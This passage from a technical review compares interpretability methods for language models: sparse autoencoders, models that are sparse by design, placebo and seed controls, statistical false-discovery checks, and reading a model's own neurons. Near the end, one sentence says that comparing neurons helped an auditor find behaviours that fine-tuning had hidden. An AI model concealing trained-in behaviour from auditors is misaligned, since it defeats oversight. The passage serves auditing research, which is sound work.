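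Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was wider after all the models had been trained to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five others averaged 45.4%. Differences in data and computation could explain much of this. No one trained an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, so the module's own effect on scores at that size is unknown.

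### The four designs compared

All four studies tested whether an intervention had its intended effect, and two also rated the quality of the text. None measured whether changing one concept also changed others, as the test with French, politeness and refunds would.

| Model | Constraint | Supervision | Cost | Evidence of control | Remaining leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook Features | 8 on/off latents per attention head | None | 410M model performs like an ordinary 160M one | Groups of latents produce a topic in up to 95% of texts | Residual stream; MLPs without codebooks |
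| TopK Language Models | 64 of up to 2,048 dimensions | None | ARC-Easy falls from 64% to 33% | A few examples with single latents | Last two layers are dense |
| ParityTransformer | 48 of 32,768 latents at each MLP | None | 6.7 to 9.4 times the tokens; 8 to 14 times the expense | Fewer edits to flip answers; weak steering | Residual stream; attention |
| Steerling-8B | 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, in second stage | Concept labels; steering phases | 51.6% against a peer average of 57.8% | Average concept rating of 1.25 out of 2 | Residual channel; all layers before the module |

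### What sparsity contributes by itself

Steerling-8B has the strongest steering results of the four, but they are hard to attribute to sparsity. The names of its known concepts come from labels. Madsen and colleagues trained the model on the same 10 billion tokens with and without the steering phases, and the phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving quality. There is no such comparison for the limit of 160 concepts, so its effect on meaning or control is unknown.

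Korznikov and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their sparse model used no concept labels or steering training. They compared it with two dense models, one with the same number of neurons and one with about the same loss. They ran a version of AutoInterp on 100 neurons from each model, in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses that description to predict which new texts activate the neuron.

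| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. The extra width accounts for about 6 percentage points of the improvement and the sparsity constraint for about 20. This is good evidence that built-in sparsity can make single latents easier to interpret, at least in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Matching the dense model's loss took eight times as many neurons. From 35 models with different widths and limits, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss.

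Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability with all the others switched off. One of the 11 responded to hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. But switching off all 11 and leaving the rest of the model running still left "eat" with about a fifth of its original probability, so the model also had other ways to predict the word.

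## Placebo and repeat tests

A latent can look meaningful even if the model behind it has learned nothing. Suppose a network with random weights processes letters, some of them in French. The word "merci" produces similar activations each time because it always passes through the same weights. An SAE trained on these activations can learn a latent that fires on "merci". The description "the word merci" would predict the latent's activity almost perfectly, and most of the letters that activate it would be in French.

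Two kinds of control work like the placebo in a drug trial because they remove the ingredient that is supposed to matter. Training an SAE on an untrained network removes whatever the model learned, and giving an SAE random dictionary directions removes part of what the SAE learned. Researchers can also repeat the training with a new random seed for the SAE's starting weights, a different dictionary size, or another change that should make little difference if the latents are real parts of the model.

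### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several untrained versions. One was the model before its first training step. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either randomized the vectors that represent individual tokens too or kept them as trained. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that "merci" gave the model a different input each time it occurred.

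They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with a variant of the usual description test. A language model was given a latent's description and a text with some tokens marked, and judged whether those tokens activated the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped across the layers. The noise control scored close to chance. A consistent link between tokens and activations was therefore enough for good scores, even in an untrained model.

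The latents themselves differed between trained and untrained models, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on one token and three bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the untrained models it stayed low, so most latents were still tied to one or a few tokens, such as "merci", rather than to a broader property, such as the text being in French.

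The overlap in scores also depends on the model and the data. It was weaker in the smallest Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In chess-playing models, Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be.

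These results undermine the claim that a high average interpretability score shows that an SAE has found what a model learned. The descriptions can still be correct, as "the word merci" is for the latent in the untrained network.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE's training. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

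The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well one latent, or five together, can identify a labelled concept such as a profession or a language. Editing uses the *RAVEL* test, which measures how well one attribute of a city can be changed while the others are preserved. All figures are averages over three seeds.

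| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

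Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. In their headline comparison, they use the best baseline for each measure, so the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different SAEs. Over all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. With only three seeds per SAE, some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences. The margins were often small, though, so a good score still shouldn't be treated as proof.

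The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak placebo. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can be 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new, learned one. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with each other, so a learned part of 0.6 is large. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the learned part to at most 0.31. The SAE then scored 0.64 for single-latent probing and 0.68 for editing, so most of its performance did not depend on the larger learned part.

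An edit that does nothing still gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it leaves the other attributes alone. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similarity of their scores means only that none of them edited well.

These tests most clearly undermine the inference that a dictionary with a good benchmark score has found the model's own factors. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept fairly well by chance. An edit that changes a model's answer is still evidence of control, wherever its direction came from. But if a partly random dictionary works equally well for editing, successful edits are no reason to think that the latents are the units in which the model computes.

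Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with known factors that was much harder than most. They packed 3,200 factors into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all factors were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200 yet explained about 67% of the variance. When some factors were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

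### Supposed reasoning latents

Controls matter most when a latent is given an ambitious description, such as "represents reasoning". Several groups have looked for reasoning latents by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the latents that are more active on the solutions. But worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds only to those phrases would also be picked.

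In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish latents that track reasoning from those that track phrases typical of it. They required a reasoning latent to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that merely contained such phrases, and still active when the reasoning was reworded. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

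The researchers first inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into the web text. In the main experiments, this raised the activity of 1,036 of 1,400 candidate latents. The effect was large for 614 of them and weak for 255. The weak effects count less against the candidates, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens for each candidate and counted the strongest effect. A real reasoning latent might also respond slightly to words that usually accompany reasoning.

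Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the 364 candidates that had passed. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample over up to ten rounds:

- text without reasoning that raised the latent to at least half its highest activity on real reasoning;
- a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but left the latent below 5% of that activity.

None of the 248 survived. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

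This is strong evidence against reading these particular latents as reasoning detectors, but weaker evidence that no reasoning latents exist, because the candidates all came from one selection method and reasoning could be spread over many latents. A ten-round search for counterexamples might also reject latents that most people would accept. Running the same search on an uncontroversial latent, such as one for French, would show how strict it is. Ma and colleagues also raised three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B while it answered hard maths and science questions. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other, though they don't regard this kind of steering as a reliable test of whether a latent represents reasoning.

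#### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a part that varies with the wording of the reasoning and is spread over many perpendicular directions. They assume a perfect dictionary with one latent for each direction and minimise the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. This amounts to soft thresholding at λ/2.

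Suppose the cue has size 1, and the varying part also has a typical size of 1 but is spread over 100 directions. Each direction then gets only about 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. The cue's latent drops to 0.75, while nearly all the other latents become zero. The theorem limits the average squared size that survives in them to

2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√100/2 = 2.5

and φ is the standard normal density. This comes to about 1.4% of the original. With 400 directions, u is 5 and practically nothing survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

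The calculation shows that sparse codes favour whatever stays the same across examples, but not that this must be a superficial phrase. If a model had one fixed direction meaning "I am working through a problem", a sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem assumes that the fixed part is a cue, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing that made the directions most similar overall. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

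For SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its closest partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, so a good description is evidence that a latent will reappear, but only weak evidence. A single SAE also misses many interpretable latents that another would find, so failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

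The overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at a time, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This complicates the case for TopK, which avoids shrinkage and usually reconstructs better.

The random-dictionary study by Korznikov and colleagues offers one possible reason for the disagreement. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. If an SAE can explain most of the variance with directions near their random starting points, different starting points will tend to produce different directions.

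### New sizes

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes also reveals feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Such splitting makes it hard to say how many factors there are.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes to study what larger dictionaries add. They named this method stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents the same information, and the addition counts it twice. The latent can then replace its counterparts in the smaller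 SAE.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They counted a latent as new if that similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 Small or below 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both new latents and latents similar to existing ones, so the smaller SAEs were leaving some information out as well as describing some more coarsely.

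Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them. Sparsity rewards this because one combined latent can replace several active ones. For example, suppose pictures contain a red, green or blue shape that is a circle, a square or a triangle. Six latents can represent the three colours and three shapes, with two active for each picture. An SAE with room for nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. The L1 penalty falls too, as it did with the merged latent for "short". This mixing can happen even if colour and shape are completely independent, as long as the SAE has spare latents.

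Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAE latents are often not basic units, and that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. The readable parts don't prove that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from them, since related concepts may simply have similar directions.

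### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few factors, or atoms, each with a fixed direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE recovers the most common atoms first and a larger SAE recovers more of them. They call this the recovery principle.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active. For an SAE with m latents, add up the same shares for all the atoms after the m most common, and call the total T(m). The SAE is certain to recover atom i if

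pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The proof requires that no atom always occurs with another, that the SAE is nearly as accurate as any SAE of its size could be, and that its L0 matches the true number of active atoms. As with the identifiability theorems, the directions must also not come close to cancelling.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m. With C = 1, an SAE with 4,096 latents would be guaranteed to recover about 64 atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

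Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one model and 69% for the other matched a latent in all five larger SAEs when compared by direction. Matching by activity on the same texts gave 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, whereas principal component analysis, which uses no sparsity, never produced more than 15% shared directions.

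The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE, and in some cases it did. The best latent for words starting with "a" caught 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24% in the one with 2,048 latents and 95% in the largest. Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to the number of latents available. With one latent for the whole group, the SAE learns a general "a". With a few more, it learns mixtures such as "a plus ab". With enough, it can learn a separate latent for the general factor and for each specific one.

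But the largest SAE also had 128 active latents, while the smaller two had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The main cause of this splitting may therefore have been too few active latents (a low L0) rather than too small a dictionary.

### Whether the results conflict

| | Paulo and Belrose | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
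| What changed | Seed | Size | Size, data and seed |
| Activations | One vector per token, several language models | One vector per token, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | One vector per text, two embedding models |
| Rule for a match | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Highest decoder cosine at least 0.7 or 0.4 | One-to-one pairs, decoder cosine at least 0.7 |
| Main result | 30–42% shared in two large SAEs | Larger SAEs add new latents and combine old ones | About 70% of 4,096 latents persist in all larger SAEs |

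Most of the apparent conflict over stability comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. When Peng and colleagues changed only the seed, 92% of latents matched between runs with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found a somewhat lower 42% at the largest size, but their matching rule was stricter because it also covered the encoder. Both studies found that the most common latents were usually the most stable.

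The number of matched latents still rose with size, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. A larger dictionary can therefore contain more repeatable latents even though they make up a smaller share of it. Similarly, a larger SAE can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still consist mostly of new ones. For one embedding model, the 2,974 latents that persisted from the 4,096-latent SAE would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary.

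A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for a match. If French and politeness have perpendicular directions, a latent that mixes them equally has a cosine of 0.707 with each. A pure French latent in one SAE would therefore match a "polite French" latent in another. Chance can't explain such matches in thousands of dimensions, but they don't show that a factor has stayed unmixed.

Researchers disagree about what would happen with even larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues expect more combinations like "blue square", so that no dictionary size gives a final set of latents. Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to split into atoms as long as L0 rises too. The return of the general "a" latent supports this second view, but Peng and colleagues have tested only embedding models, and nobody has run the same test on the token-by-token activations used in the other two studies. A latent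 could also persist across dictionary sizes because of the text rather than the model. An SAE trained on an untrained network's activations might find its "merci" latent at every size.

### Limiting false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary can produce false matches. If someone tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at a 1% significance level, about 328 will pass by chance even if none has any link. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called knockoffs.

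A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original. It is made without the labels, so it can't add anything about sentiment that the real latents don't already contain. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the originals and knockoffs together. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

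For a latent with nothing to add, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method chooses the lowest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and tested them on 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents with a cutoff of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

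The test can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French would fail because it is irrelevant to sentiment, and a good sentiment latent could fail if other latents carried the same information. The 10% guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which fits poorly because most latents are zero most of the time and none is negative. Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would show only that a latent helps predict a label, not that it has one meaning or that changing it would change the model's behaviour.

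### Controls for a claim about one latent

Suppose someone claims that a latent represents French. Three controls are a reasonable minimum, and two stronger claims each need one more.

| Claim | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent represents French | New counterexamples: English letters that quote French, and French letters without the usual phrases | The latent follows the phrases instead of the language |
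| | The best latent for French from an SAE with a frozen random decoder, found by the same search | It does as well on the same examples |
| | Another SAE with a new seed | No latent has both a similar direction and similar activity |
| The model learned to represent French | An SAE trained on the same network with random weights | It has an equally good latent for French |
| The latent controls French | Equally strong edits to other latents and in random directions, with politeness and topic measured too | They make letters French as often, or the French latent also changes the other properties |

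These tests should use different examples from those used to choose the latent. If the claim came from searching a whole dictionary for any latent linked to a label, it also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as knockoffs. Repeating the tests with a different dictionary size is informative but not part of the minimum, because an accurate latent for French may split into accurate latents for French greetings and French complaints in a larger dictionary.

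Failing a control means something different in each row. A latent that doesn't reappear with a new seed may still describe its texts accurately, but it is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the model. Korznikov and colleagues likewise recommend using several seeds and interpreting the gap between an SAE and its random baselines separately for each measure, instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

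## Comparisons with ordinary neurons, probes and text descriptions

Someone who wants to detect French letters can do it without a sparse dictionary. A linear probe, trained on labelled letters, takes the model's activation x, calculates

w · x + b

and classifies a letter as French if the result is positive. An SAE probe does the same with the code z in place of x. The encoder computes z from x alone, so the code can't contain anything about the letter that x lacks, and it usually loses something. Peng and colleagues, in their position paper on discovering unknowns, give this as a reason why SAE probes do worse.

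The code could still make the information easier to find. With 20 labelled letters and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the French letters from the English ones perfectly, most of them by chance. If one latent already represents French, a probe limited to a few latents should find it from very few examples and be less affected by a few wrong labels.

Subhash Kantamneni and others tested SAE probes under such conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Peng and colleagues, the study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the text's last token and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. They also tried scarce data, wrong labels, and tasks in which one answer was much rarer than the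 other. The SAE classifier did not beat the ordinary one in any of these settings.

*AxBench*, the benchmark on which SAEs steered poorly, also tested how well methods detect 500 concepts in text. Four baselines did better than the SAE, including a standard linear probe (logistic regression) on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

A user might want a detector to be understandable as well as accurate. A person can learn more from a probe that uses three described latents than from a list of several thousand weights. If one of the three responds to "Paris", for example, the French detector may be relying on place names. But this helps only if the descriptions are right, and the search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning latents showed that a plausible description can easily be wrong.

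In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the SAEs used in many of these studies, published an update titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Peng and colleagues present the team's decision to deprioritise SAE research as a response to the weak results on detection and steering.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

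Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that all of them concern known concepts. In detection and steering, someone names the concept first, and the method then has to recognise or produce it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover what the concept is.

Their main example is work by Rajiv Movva and others on which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, or partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. An SAE trained on the texts produces many latents, a language model describes them in words, and the researcher looks for those that predict the outcome. The latents for headlines included protests, economic inequality and how-to questions. Those for speeches included complaints that Congress had failed to act and a less promising one for people called Katie or Kathryn. The concept doesn't have to be new, since a researcher who knows what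 surprise is may still not know that it predicts clicks.

A probe can't generate hypotheses this way, because it needs labels for a concept that someone has already chosen. Generating hypotheses also requires less of the latents than their other uses do. Once researchers have used an SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, people can rate a new set of headlines for surprise, and the researchers can check whether the more surprising ones get more clicks. The latent doesn't have to be perfectly monosemantic, or correspond to anything the language model computes with, as long as the hypothesis passes this test.

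For this reason, random-dictionary and repeat tests cast less doubt on discovery than on any other use of SAEs. Another seed would still have produced a partly different list of candidates, and some of the links with clicks will be due to chance.

The argument is weaker against other tools that produce candidates without labels. Peng and colleagues compare SAEs mainly with probes, prompts and fine-tuning. A language model's own neurons are also a list of candidates, and they need no extra training. Peng and colleagues say latents are preferable because people can explain them much more accurately than neurons, but several groups disputed that in late 2026.

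### Reading the neurons a model already has

In many current language models, a neuron in an MLP takes two readings of the residual stream x, along directions g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, so the neuron adds almost nothing when the first reading, the gate, is well below zero. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. If the gate reading is 4 and the other reading is 3, a is about 11.8. If the other reading is −3, a is about −11.8 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can have different meanings, as the positive and negative values of the ParityTransformer's latents did.

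A neuron already has a way of reading the activation and a direction w to write, both of which an SAE has to learn for each latent. The model itself computes with the neuron, so there is no reconstruction error. Judging neurons by the texts that activate them can give a very different count of polysemantic neurons than judging them by what w adds to the output.

#### Superposition and the early evidence

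Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the basic premise of the sparse approach, which is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated factors together (superposition). Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts neurons that combine cars with something unrelated.

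For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single job with an offshoot, though someone who looked only at the texts could reasonably count two.

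Looking at the output can also show that apparent exceptions aren't exceptions. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool that flagged the functions as unrelated had examined only the preceding text.

Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis, and it does not rule out superposition elsewhere. Neurons exist only in the MLPs, but many SAEs work on the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects superposition.

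#### Strong activations and their circuits

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, disputes the claim that neurons are too messy to serve as units of analysis. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the computation goes through the strong activations. For each of these, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

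Under this method, a neuron can respond to texts that look unrelated and still count as having one role, if the rest of the network drives it and uses it in the same way each time. Tigges and colleagues argue that this standard is better because whether a set of texts shares "one concept" depends partly on who is judging. They claim only that each neuron's important activations serve a few functions, not that every neuron means one thing.

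AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. It also used them to estimate the neuron's activity token by token. When Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and substituted these estimates where it fired strongly, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The second model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

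The second result is the most informative, because it tests whether the description captures the information the language model uses from the neuron. The first is a fairly easy test. For a neuron described as "French", a random web page is a much easier case than an English letter that quotes French. None of the three tests measures whether changing a neuron affects only one behaviour.

These scores are also hard to reconcile with results from the small models that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, where sorting new texts using descriptions of ordinary dense neurons was only 60–67% accurate. The gap could be due to the very large difference in model size, or to the use of agents that could run their own experiments to write the more recent descriptions.

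#### How many neurons a token needs

The 92.2% figure came from one model. The short study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needed far more of them per token. The other families that don't use mixture-of-experts layers showed the same pattern.

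| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These totals cover all layers, whereas an SAE's L0 covers one, but they are still far larger than the 100 or so active latents typical of an SAE. An SAE's list is shorter partly because it leaves information in the reconstruction error. A list of neuron activations describes the MLPs exactly, but it may have hundreds of thousands of entries for a single token.

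inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested looks less sparse when one includes its shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Under their rule, it then keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

Expert neurons look very selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens. But an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it. If an expert received only French text, all its neurons would seem to be about French. To check for this effect, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons in two models looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends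 less on the token.

For one behaviour, the relevant neurons can be far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits, the sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task, were as sparse when built from MLP neurons as when built from SAE latents. This is the most direct challenge to the sparse dictionary, because sparsity is the property it is supposed to supply. Even if few neurons matter for one task, very many may still matter for everything the model does with a token.

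#### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap (2026) go furthest in judging neurons by what they add, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In this study, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they answer three objections to working with neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

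Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires in a question about a password-cracking tool and in a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although the neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. An automatic description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

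This result is more about controlling the model than about what the neuron means. The neuron always writes along the same direction, so its direct effect is fairly easy to state. But someone monitoring the model can't tell from the neuron's activity whether the subject is hacking or scripture. Switching it off might also disturb answers on both subjects, so it controls one word rather than one behaviour. The neuron is still polysemantic by SAE researchers' definition, but Shone and Dunlap deny that this makes it uninterpretable.

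To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. On the third, they agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, not just one. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and what they add. The neurons were better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers also beat SAEs, so neurons are in roughly the same position as SAEs on detection, but they don't require training a dictionary. Steering with the neurons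 worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

Neurons are particularly useful for studying how further training changed a model. Each neuron keeps its position in the network, so Shone and Dunlap could compare it directly with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. A crosscoder has to learn shared latents first, and its L1 penalty can produce spurious differences between the models.

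### Written descriptions in place of latents

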